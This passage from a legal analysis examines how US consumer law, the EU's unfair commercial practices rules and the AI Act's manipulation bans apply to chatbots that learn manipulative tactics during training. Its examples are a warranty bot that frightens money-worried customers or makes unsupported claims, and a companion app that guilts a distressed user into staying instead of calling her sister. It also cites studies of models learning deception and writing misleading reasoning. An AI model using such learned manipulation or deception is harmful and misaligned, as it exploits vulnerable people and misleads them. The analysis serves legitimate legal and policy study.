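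The court's adviser had taken a wider view in the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*. Emiliou thought that a trader can exercise undue influence through how it presents an offer, and that the average consumer may be unable to act rationally when buying under emotional stress. He also cited *Orange Polska*, an earlier judgment that having customers sign contracts in front of a courier was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier warned that any delay would mean worse terms.

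After *Compass Banca*, a regulator would struggle to prove that pitch C is aggressive. Dwelling on a repair bill is a way of presenting an offer, so the regulator would have to show additional pressure, such as a warning that the price will rise tomorrow, and that the shop held a position of power. A customer who has just written that he lost his job may have suffered the kind of misfortune Article 9 describes, though general money worries may not be grave enough. Article 9 also requires the trader to be aware of the misfortune, and here only a program read the message.

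The general clause looks more promising. A salesperson can mention repair bills in good faith, but it is harder to say that a system acts in good faith when it picks out people short of money and frightens them. The sales figures are good evidence that pitch C changes decisions. The shop could reply that the customer had all the facts and that a frightened person can still make an informed decision.

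The companion's plea is closer to pressure than framing is. Krook points out that emotional dependence makes people easier to exploit, which could put the app's operator in a position of power. The UCPD's list of practices that are always unfair bans one appeal to guilt, in which a trader tells a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the consumer buys. That ban does not cover an appeal to a companion's hurt feelings, and an authority cannot extend it by analogy because the list is exhaustive.

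The main weakness in a case against the farewell is the requirement of a transactional decision. Under the Commission's guidance, choosing to continue using a service is such a decision, but a court might not accept that staying half a minute longer in a free chat qualifies. The case would be easier to win if the companion made the same plea when the user tried to cancel a paid subscription.

The table applies each test to the two examples. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative systems has its own conditions.

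| Test and element | Pitch C to a worried customer | Companion's guilt-inducing farewell |
|---|---|---|
| US unfairness: substantial injury | Uncertain; depends on the warranty's value to him | Fails if the only loss is a short delay |
| US unfairness: not reasonably avoidable | Probably fails | Probably fails for most adults |
| US unfairness: not outweighed by benefits | Probably passes | Passes |
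| US ban on abusive practices: financial product | Fails for the shop; passes for a lender | Fails |
| US ban on abusive practices: unreasonable advantage | Uncertain; stronger if the chatbot poses as his adviser | Does not arise |
| EU general clause: contrary to professional diligence | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| EU general clause: material distortion | Uncertain; depends partly on which consumer a court has in mind | Uncertain; may involve no transactional decision |
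| EU aggressive practices: undue influence | Probably fails without added pressure | May pass for a dependent user |
| EU aggressive practices: impaired freedom and changed decision | Uncertain | Uncertain; stronger when she tries to cancel a subscription |

"Passes" means that a regulator could establish the element.

### The average consumer and the personalised pitch

Ordinary customers buy slightly less after hearing pitch C than after hearing plain facts. If the average consumer represents all the shop's customers, a court could conclude that the pitch does not persuade the average consumer to buy. But about two-thirds of the worried customers who buy after hearing the pitch would not have bought after hearing plain facts.

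If the shop printed pitch C on a poster, a lawyer could ask beforehand how a typical buyer would react to it. But the chatbot shows pitch C only to people it works on, so the typical buyer never sees it.

Article 5(2) partly allows for this. It refers to the average consumer *whom the practice reaches*, or to the average member of a particular group if the trader directs the practice at that group. Under the learned policy, pitch C reaches only customers with money worries, so a court could judge it by its effect on them.

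Article 5(3) of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* has a further rule for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this effect, the court assesses the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. The article does not list debt as a cause of vulnerability. The Commission's 2021 guidance extends the concept to vulnerability that depends on circumstances, but a court may disagree.

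The foreseeability requirement suits learned tactics better than Article 9's awareness requirement, because a court can ask what a careful trader would have expected even if nobody at the shop knew what the chatbot was doing. The shop would struggle to call the targeting unforeseeable now that Williams and colleagues have shown a chatbot singling out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded bad advice.

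Either rule is harder to apply when the group has no obvious description. A system might learn that pitch C works on people who type short messages late at night and have checked the price three times. These people hardly form a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and some may be susceptible only that evening. At the extreme, the chatbot writes a different message for each customer, so the average recipient of a message is its only recipient. A court that judged the message by its effect on that person would in practice have abandoned the average consumer test, which the Court of Justice treats as an objective standard independent of any particular person's knowledge.

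This problem affects the American unfairness test less because the test considers injury to actual consumers. Losses to 160 people still count even though the chatbot treated 8,000 others differently. The FTC would still have to show that the 160 could not reasonably have avoided their losses.

### Digital vulnerability

Natali Helberger and co-authors argue that almost anyone can be vulnerable in a digital market, because the trader designs the setting, holds the data and can look for the moment when a person is easiest to influence. For example, a man with savings and a secure job may be an easy target on the night his kitchen floods. Their 2021 study for the European consumer organisation BEUC examined the shortcomings of the existing categories of average, vulnerable and targeted consumers when businesses profile people online. On their view, vulnerability depends on the relationship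 between trader and consumer as well as on the consumer's own traits.

*When the Internet Gets Under Our Skin* uses a scheme by Cartwright to define vulnerability more precisely. *Pressure vulnerability* means that a person is more susceptible to hard selling, and *impact vulnerability* means that a bad choice harms them more. The man with the flooded kitchen has only pressure vulnerability, since he can afford to waste $90. The shop's worried customers have both kinds, which gives a court a better reason to protect them.

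The current standard also faces an empirical objection. Davola (2025), in *Towards the “real” consumer*, writes that behavioural studies rarely find a real person who resembles the average consumer.

In *Compass Banca*, the Italian court had referred to the growing risk of cognitive influence in modern markets, so the Court of Justice could have moved towards Helberger's view. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, note that it did not take up the point. They describe the judgment as a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold, and they expect national courts to disagree about when a distortion is "duly established". A shop with a learning chatbot may be in a weaker position than the bank in that case, because its records compare pitch C with plain facts on the same kind of customer, which is better evidence of an effect than most sellers have.

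The main objection to treating everyone as potentially vulnerable is that traders need to know in advance what they may say. Dickinson makes a similar complaint about Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which bans interfaces that manipulate users or impair their free and informed decisions. Dickinson argues that the ban covers truthful but especially persuasive offers if officials think consumers would be better off declining them, and that this makes companies less willing to try new designs. Without a fixed standard, a human salesperson who mentioned burst hoses could not tell whether the remark was lawful unless she knew how frightened and how poor her customer was.

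The concept of the average consumer was meant to limit such uncertainty. Emiliou explains that it comes from cases in which the court weighed the risk of misleading people against the free movement of goods. The Commission similarly considers it disproportionate to protect the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer".

This objection is strong against a general duty not to exploit anyone's weakness, but less convincing when a company's software already sorts customers by what persuades them, because the company can check the software's records to see whom a pitch works on. *Who is the average consumer?* also argues that the benchmark was never purely factual, since judges who apply it must decide how much protection buyers should have. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would guide that decision with new wording on vulnerability.

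### Earlier warnings and the current view of US enforcers

In 1999, long before firms sold through chatbots, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar described the commercial exploitation of consumers' biases, which they called market manipulation and regarded as an inevitable market failure. Ryan Calo extended the theory in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2013), which Hinrichs and De Hert summarise as an account of how technology increasingly enables businesses to exploit consumers' departures from rational choice. A company that deals with customers through software can, like the warranty chatbot, look for one person's weaknesses instead of relying on those that most people share.

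FTC staff applied the same concern to generative AI in *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post by Michael Atleson on the agency's business blog. Atleson warned that chatbots benefit from "unearned human trust", because people may assume that a machine is impartial, or that a chatbot using personal pronouns and emojis is on their side. He was concerned about companies that "deliberately or not" steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions, for example about money or health. He added that a practice can be unlawful even if it does not harm every customer. On this reading, the shop could not defend pitch C by saying that nobody intended it or that most customers ignored it.

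Atleson also wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their intended goals. This is looser than the statute's test for unfairness, which requires a substantial injury. The companion's user meant to leave and stayed, so the farewell fits Atleson's description, but it still involves no substantial injury.

The post gave a staff lawyer's view and did not bind the FTC. The agency has since changed direction under President Trump. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the FTC removed posts about the dangers of AI from Khan's time as chair, including one called *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*. The FTC's July proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), concerns only deception.

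The proposal is still ambitious in extending deception law from companies' claims about AI products to the design and optimisation of the models themselves, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes. But the FTC is mainly worried about hidden ideological aims, and Techdirt objects that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumers.

The FTC still scrutinizes some manipulative design. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. That month, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. These actions suggest that the FTC still objects to designs that cost people money they did not agree to pay. It has not turned Atleson's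 wider warning about emotional influence into policy, but the unfairness test remains in the statute, and a later Commission could apply it to such influence.

State enforcers are closer to Atleson's position. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide alleged that the company's chatbots had fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the investigation identified potential consumer protection violations. The company has since entered bankruptcy, and on 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and other consumers in any sale of the business. Character.AI had recently restricted minors' access to some features, but the states pointed out that the change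 was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it.

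## Bans written specifically for manipulative AI

Consumer law is hard to apply to the fear pitch, which contains no false statement, and to the companion's farewell, which involves no purchase. Two bans in the EU's AI Act require neither. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied to developers and deployers since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking either ban.

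The Act leaves most of the key terms undefined. The main guide to their meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), whose content the Commission approved two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

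### The ban on harmful manipulation

Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

- someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the objective or effect of these techniques is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
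- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to

The regulator must also show a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the bans by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists this link as a fifth condition.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. They matter little in a text chat, where manipulative techniques matter more. The European Commission understands manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. They typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or difficult circumstances. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist,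 so it does not follow the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. An AI companion's open plea for a user to stay could therefore qualify. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The wording on distorted behaviour closely resembles the UCPD's, and the Commission uses that directive as a guide. A likely effect is enough. A regulator would normally consider the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets. However, the Commission accepts that this may not work for highly personalised manipulation, where an authority may consider the effect on a specific individual. This would avoid the average-consumer test's difficulty with individually written messages.

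The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission would consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant.

### Tactics that a system learned by itself

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only in systems intended to change people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to.

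The second change makes the ban well suited to learned tactics. The European Commission's guidelines expressly cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Commission says this can happen because the training data contain many examples of manipulation (it cites Carroll and colleagues here) or because manipulation earns the system better ratings during training. A system may also learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance, and Willis predicted something similar for sales algorithms.

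The Commission gives one example of a chatbot whose provider (the company that put it on the market) meant it to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and leads them to exercise too much, without rest or water. If this was reasonably likely to cause a heart attack or another serious health problem, and the provider took no appropriate measures to prevent it, the provider has broken the ban even though it meant to help.

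The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any likely significant harm. It does not explain how to tell an incidental remark from a technique. One test, suggested by the way the warranty chatbot learned pitch C, is whether training has made a remark more frequent because it sells. If so, the system is using the remark for its effect. A frightening remark made to one customer and never repeated would be incidental. The shop's records of who received which pitch would show the difference.

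A judge might still read "purposefully" in its ordinary sense and decide that a manipulative technique requires a human purpose. The judge could add that the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. But the ban applies to techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior, and the word "effect" would add little if a person always had to intend the manipulation.

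It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques. The Commission treats deception as a separate category that requires no such purpose. A regulator that could allege either manipulation or deception would be safer alleging deception, but this does not help with pitch C.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) requires that the system exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, by any technique. The exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, as the European Commission explains, children and other people in these groups are already less able to make one.

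The Commission's examples of AI that exploits vulnerable people include a toy that rewards children for dangerous climbing, a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products, and a system that targets older people with offers of unnecessary insurance. The economic category of vulnerability covers people in extreme poverty and may cover people who are temporarily unemployed or heavily in debt. The UCPD's article on vulnerable groups does not mention these economic circumstances.

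Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission considers it something that anyone may experience. This leaves many users of companion apps outside that ban, although Article 5(1)(a) may still protect them. The man with the flooded kitchen is also outside Article 5(1)(b), because his vulnerability comes from the flood and not from belonging to a listed group.

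A system can exploit poor people even if it has no record of who is poor. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products in low-income postcodes. The Commission would not apply the ban to a system that relies on more general clues, such as a customer's phone model or travel habits. A system that accidentally affects poor people more than others does not automatically exploit them either. That changes if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does not correct it.

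The warranty chatbot, which chooses pitch C when a customer's messages contain certain words, is a borderline case. Those words resemble the postcodes if they correlate closely with serious debt, and the phone model if they identify only people who are careful with money.

### Lawful persuasion and personalised advertising

According to recital 29 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission accepts that a company may use AI to tailor advertisements to people's preferences, but it gives as an example of manipulation a system that secretly infers a shopper's emotions and offers her more expensive products when she is most likely to buy.

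The Commission says persuasion is open about its aims, relies on accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable, as when people knowingly take a language course that uses one. A practice is also more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with data protection and consumer law.

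By these standards, the shop may truthfully mention repair bills. Secretly choosing which customers hear about them is harder to defend, because a customer might take the warning differently if he knew that the chatbot gave it only to people who sounded worried about money.

Taken literally, the Commission's account of persuasion would exclude much ordinary selling. It says persuasion involves aligning the interests of both sides and explaining the system's objectives, but many salespeople just want the sale and few explain how they choose their arguments. This makes little practical difference as long as the ban also requires significant harm. If the EU removed that condition, regulators would have to decide which honest appeals to emotion are manipulative, and a company that guessed wrong could face a very large fine.

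### The warranty and the companion

Suppose the shop sells in the EU and uses pitch C on its worried customers. Suppose also that a woman tells her companion app late at night that she no longer feels safe alone and is going to call her sister. The app has learned that pleading keeps people chatting, so it replies that it will be hurt if she leaves and that nobody else understands her. She stays and does not call her sister.

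| Condition | Pitch C to a worried customer | Plea to the user in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a): manipulative or deceptive technique | Uncertain; the words are true, but the selection is hidden | Probably passes |
| Article 5(1)(a): impaired decision and distorted behaviour | Uncertain; he has the facts, but the pitch triples sales | Probably passes if she would otherwise have called |
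| Article 5(1)(b): exploits a listed vulnerability | May pass for heavy debt; probably fails for general money worries | Fails for loneliness alone; may pass if she is a child or has a disability |
| Article 5(1)(b): distorted behaviour | Probably passes | Probably passes if she would otherwise have called |
| Both: significant harm | Probably fails | May pass |

The harm requirement is the main obstacle in the warranty case, where the buyer may overpay by $54. The European Commission considers how many people a system harms, as the FTC does, but it expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A loss of $54 is far less serious than the lost savings and increased debt in the Commission's example of insurance sold to older people.

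The Commission accepts that vulnerable people may suffer significant harm from something that would do others little harm. But one unnecessary warranty would rarely do serious damage to a household budget. The harm might be significant if the chatbot persuaded a customer who was already deep in debt to borrow money to insure every appliance in the house.

The companion could cause significant harm even if its user loses no money. The Commission's examples include a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, and a chatbot that promotes self-harm. A plea to stay is a less direct cause of harm, and an authority would have to show that keeping this woman from seeking help was reasonably likely to cause her significant harm.

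It would also have to consider what the provider could have foreseen. The Commission does not blame a provider for a depression that has other causes in the person's life and that the provider could not have known about. The woman, however, had described her state in the chat. The provider would be in a much better position if the app recognised such messages, stopped trying to keep her talking and directed her to help. An engaging app that does not cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency falls outside the ban.

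### Are the bans too narrow?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions in Article 5 of the AI Act set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements. Because Article 5 requires significant harm, a company could use a manipulative system on millions of people without breaking it if the system harmed each of them only a little. The UCPD does not require significant harm.

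The main defence of the high threshold is that Article 5 does not have to deal with every case. In its first review of the list of prohibited practices, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission explains that the bans mainly address gaps in other EU law. A practice that is not harmful enough for Article 5 may still breach the UCPD.

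Data protection law may also apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and that European data protection authorities regard dark patterns and nudging as breaches of that requirement. A shop that uses a customer's remarks about money to choose a sales pitch might therefore have to defend its use of the data, even if the warranty did him no serious harm.

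This defence is reasonably convincing for sales conversations, although it is uncertain whether the UCPD prohibits pitch C. The defence is weaker when nobody is buying anything. Suppose a companion app gradually persuades a man to spend his evenings with it instead of his friends. He pays nothing, and he becomes lonelier but not ill. The harm may be too small for Article 5, and a court may find no transactional decision for the UCPD to protect. Lawmakers could reasonably leave this case alone, given Sunstein's concern about vague and overbroad rights, but they could not justify doing so by assuming that consumer law protects him.

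The ban can cover harm that builds up over many conversations, which is Krook's concern. The European Commission recognises that psychological harm may accumulate and take time to appear, and it cites recital 29 in support of considering cumulative effects. It also mentions addiction-like behaviour. But slow harm would be difficult to prove. The experiment on farewells measured how long people stayed after a single message. To show that a companion made its users ill over a year, an authority would want to compare them with similar people who used a version without the tactic, and that comparison is easy for the company to run but not for an outsider.

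The bans may also fail to cover answers that are fluent, confident and wrong. The Commission considers that a hallucinating system may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. For this exception to apply, the system must also be kept out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary mentions only the warning, which makes the exception look wider than it is.

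The exception could still protect a provider whose chatbot gives someone a well-written but disastrously wrong answer about his pension, but it should not protect one whose system, like the chatbot with pitch B, keeps making false claims because people respond to them. Telling the two apart requires training records or tests of the model, because a false sentence looks the same in a transcript whatever its cause.

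### Enforcement since August 2026

Authorities could not enforce the bans until 2 August 2026, eighteen months after companies had to start obeying them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, so an appliance shop that built its chatbot on another company's model would answer to one of them.

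Amendments adopted in July 2026 gave the AI Office its powers over these systems, including inspections, binding commitments and periodic penalty payments. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules for the Office's investigations. The Commission published the draft on 12 October and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Restarting the period could matter in cases of slow psychological harm, which may take a long time to investigate.

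Neither manipulation ban appears to have led to a public case by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories, not manipulation, as the first test of the Act's enforcement. The absence of cases after four months is weak evidence about the bans themselves. In May, the Commission reported that member states were still designating the authorities that would enforce the bans.

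When the European Commission reviewed the EU's list of banned AI practices, most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list, largely because they had no practical experience with it. The Commission had set two conditions for reviewing the list: there must be a harmful practice that the current bans do not cover, and other EU law must leave a gap. A lonely man's companion app might meet the second condition, but supporters of a wider ban would still need evidence that such apps seriously undermine people's rights.

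The EU has already added one ban to the list. It covers AI-generated sexual content made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and it took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban targets a type of content, which is easier to recognise than a manipulative technique.

### An American proposal that restricts data instead

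Disclosure laws for companion chatbots, such as those of New York and California, do not stop the chatbots from manipulating people. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes stronger rules. It is model legislation written for three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

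The bill restricts the information a chatbot could use to manipulate someone, rather than banning manipulation itself. Companies could not use chat logs to choose or personalise advertisements. They could not profile a user's personality or behaviour beyond what was needed to fulfil the user's express request. They would need an adult's active consent before training on that person's conversations, and could not train on minors' conversations at all.

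These rules avoid the question of which appeals are manipulative, but they do not fit pitch C perfectly. The bill defines an advertisement as something a chatbot provider displays in return for payment or another benefit from the brand or seller. A shop that promotes its own warranty may therefore fall outside the advertising rule. The profiling rule is more likely to apply, though the shop could argue that money worries are a circumstance and not a behavioural characteristic.

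The consent requirement might do more, because it limits what the system can learn. But the system needs only about 360 chats with worried customers to learn the fear pitch. It would have enough if 18% of those 2,000 customers let their chats be used, assuming the customers who agreed resembled the rest.

The bill would also make companies liable for any injury that their chatbots cause users, even if the companies took all reasonable care. The woman in crisis would have to prove that her companion caused her an injury, but not that it used a manipulative technique or impaired her ability to make an informed decision, as a regulator must under Article 5(1)(a). The bill does not define "injury", so a court would have to decide whether the term covers psychological harm or money lost on an overpriced warranty.

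Strict liability of this kind gives companies a strong reason to look for harmful tactics before their users discover them. But it treats a company that installed good safeguards the same as one that installed none if both cause an injury. Some companies might respond by barring their chatbots from talking to distressed people, including people a careful chatbot could have directed to help.

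## Who answers for a learned tactic, and how it can be proved

Fraud requires a speaker who lies or does not care about the truth. But pitch B, the unsupported claim that most people regret skipping cover, came from a program, and no one at the shop had chosen the sentence. A customer who bought the shop's warranty because of that pitch might still feel that the shop had defrauded him.

His best argument would be that the shop trained a chatbot on sales and let it state facts that nobody checked, so it did not care whether they were true. That might work if an employee had warned the managers and they had ignored the warning. Otherwise, the shop could answer that it had been careless, and in *Derry v Peek* the House of Lords held that carelessness alone is not deceit.

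He could also argue that a company knows whatever is in its computers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a New Jersey case for the rule that a corporation has notice of the contents of its own records. The shop stores every chat, so under that rule it had notice that the chatbot was making the claim, but that doesn't mean it knew the claim was false.

### Where knowledge still matters

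Consumer law mostly avoids this problem because few of its bans require intent. But what a company knew can still affect how much it has to pay and whether anyone else is liable.

The FTC can order the shop to stop using pitch B regardless of what the shop knew. Getting customers' money back is harder if the shop broke only the general ban in Section 5, because the agency usually has to obtain a final order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties for breaking one of the FTC's specific rules require actual knowledge or knowledge implied by the circumstances. A shop that never read its chatbot's sentences might therefore have to drop pitch B but be able to keep the $36,000 it took from ordinary customers. State laws can be tougher. Gillis and colleagues report that a typical state statute lets the attorney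 general seek civil penalties and restitution, and that many states allow consumers to claim multiple or minimum damages.

Criminal law usually requires more. Under Utah's criminal code (*Utah § 76-2-107*, 2024), a person who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" a generative AI to commit an offence may be guilty of it. That would cover a manager who told the chatbot to lie, but probably not one who asked it for more sales.

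Knowledge also matters when a company supplies a tool that someone else uses to deceive. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed product reviews from very little information. Two commissioners dissented, and the agency set its order aside in December 2025. How much a supplier must know before it is liable remains disputed.

The EU may add its own knowledge test. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation to replace the UCPD. Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing only if the trader is reasonably certain that it is dealing with a child or a vulnerable person (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out. If a chatbot set prices using a customer's remarks about his debts, a court would have to decide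 whether the trader knew what its chatbot had read.

Rules that depend on what a company actually knew can give it an incentive not to investigate. An engineer who breaks down sales by type of customer may create the knowledge that exposes the company to a penalty. This incentive is weaker where the law also counts what a reasonable person would have known.

### Objective standards for programs without intentions

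In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin want to extend that approach to all uses of AI. They describe today's programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and they worry that rules based on intention could make companies immune when they act through AI. One remedy they propose is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by their conduct. They would be liable if they failed to act reasonably, even where the law would require a human who did the same thing as the program to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

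One argument is that the law considers a speaker's state of mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of saying valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear does not silence it. But fear of liability can silence the company behind it. A shop that was liable for every careless sentence might restrict its chatbot to repeating the catalogue. Customers would lose little from a more limited warranty pitch, but they could lose more if a general assistant stopped answering medical questions.

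Under the presumption, a court would presume that the shop's chatbot intended customers to believe pitch B and buy the warranty. A fraud claim would still require knowledge that the pitch was false, or indifference to its truth. Under the reasonableness standard, the customer would win if a careful shop would have checked the pitch. This works well for compensation, but it makes fraud close to negligence and no longer distinguishes a cheat from a careless seller. Courts could preserve the distinction by reserving punitive damages for cases where a person at the company knew the pitch was false.

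Ordinary negligence law also has a gap, because in the United States it generally does not compensate purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception that could cover pitch B, but pitch C, the fear pitch, contains no false statement.

The shop might also say that it could not have foreseen what the chatbot would learn. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the exact path to the harm was novel or obscure. The same reasoning fits learned tactics. Nobody at the shop could have predicted a sentence about regret, but Willis published her prediction in 2020 and experiments have since supported it. The shop would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have expected a system rewarded only for sales to make false claims.

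*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) retains the idea of intention and proposes factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The law would then attribute that conduct to people or companies, without making the system a legal person. This approach is more flexible than a general presumption, but companies would find the result harder to predict.

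### Systems that obey the law themselves

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that comply. They compare an agent to an imaginary knife that could detect when someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract. An agent could have duties without having rights, and its developers and users would remain accountable.

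They hold that intent can still be relevant without a human mind. In their view, an intention may be largely a disposition to do what furthers a goal, and a program can have such a disposition. Courts could infer it from the system's instructions, its training and any reasoning it wrote down. They also suggest a rule that an AI "knows" whatever someone has entered into it. Under this rule, the warranty chatbot knew about a customer's money worries as soon as he typed them, although a court would need a further rule to treat the shop as knowing about them too.

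A sales chatbot's written reasoning may be unreliable evidence of what it knew. The models that Wei and colleagues trained became more likely to judge invented claims true, so a chatbot's reasoning could make a falsehood it learned in training look like an honest mistake. Some of the models also recited the rules and then broke them.

A law-following chatbot would be most useful where the rule is clear. For example, it could refuse to make a factual claim that the shop has no evidence for. But it could not reliably decide whether pitch C breaches the UCPD's general clause, because even lawyers cannot reliably decide that. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines further technical limits and cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a legal parallel.

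O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on high-stakes uses such as government work, and they present their idea as a complement to liability. Their reasons for wanting prevention also apply to sales tactics. An AI agent's unlawful behaviour can be hard to detect, its effects can be hard to prove, and a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm.

### Responsibility for what a chatbot tells customers

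In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The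 tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal said Air Canada's argument implied that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but people often report those words as the airline's own. The case has limited weight because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody knows whether it had learned anything. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. By contrast, *CHS Tour Services* established that proper care does not excuse a misleading statement under the UCPD.

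Two American states have written laws that bar defendants from blaming the AI. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is no defence that generative AI made an unlawful statement or committed an unlawful act. The rule covers the statutes that Utah's consumer protection division enforces. *S.B. 256*, a 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature, takes the same approach to libel and slander.

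Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company.

The practical effect may be small. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers have tried this defence. The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), reports no known case in which it succeeded. Another law firm, Wiley, expected courts to reject it where a company controls the tool (*AI Chatbots*, 2025). Business groups feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about the AI, so the Senate amended it to clarify which evidence and defences remain available. The shop could therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen pitch B, or that the developer was at fault.

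### When the shop sets only the sales target

Suppose the shop rents its chatbot from a developer, sets a target for warranty sales and takes no part in the training. The developer trained the model on chats from many shops, and the model already uses pitches B and C.

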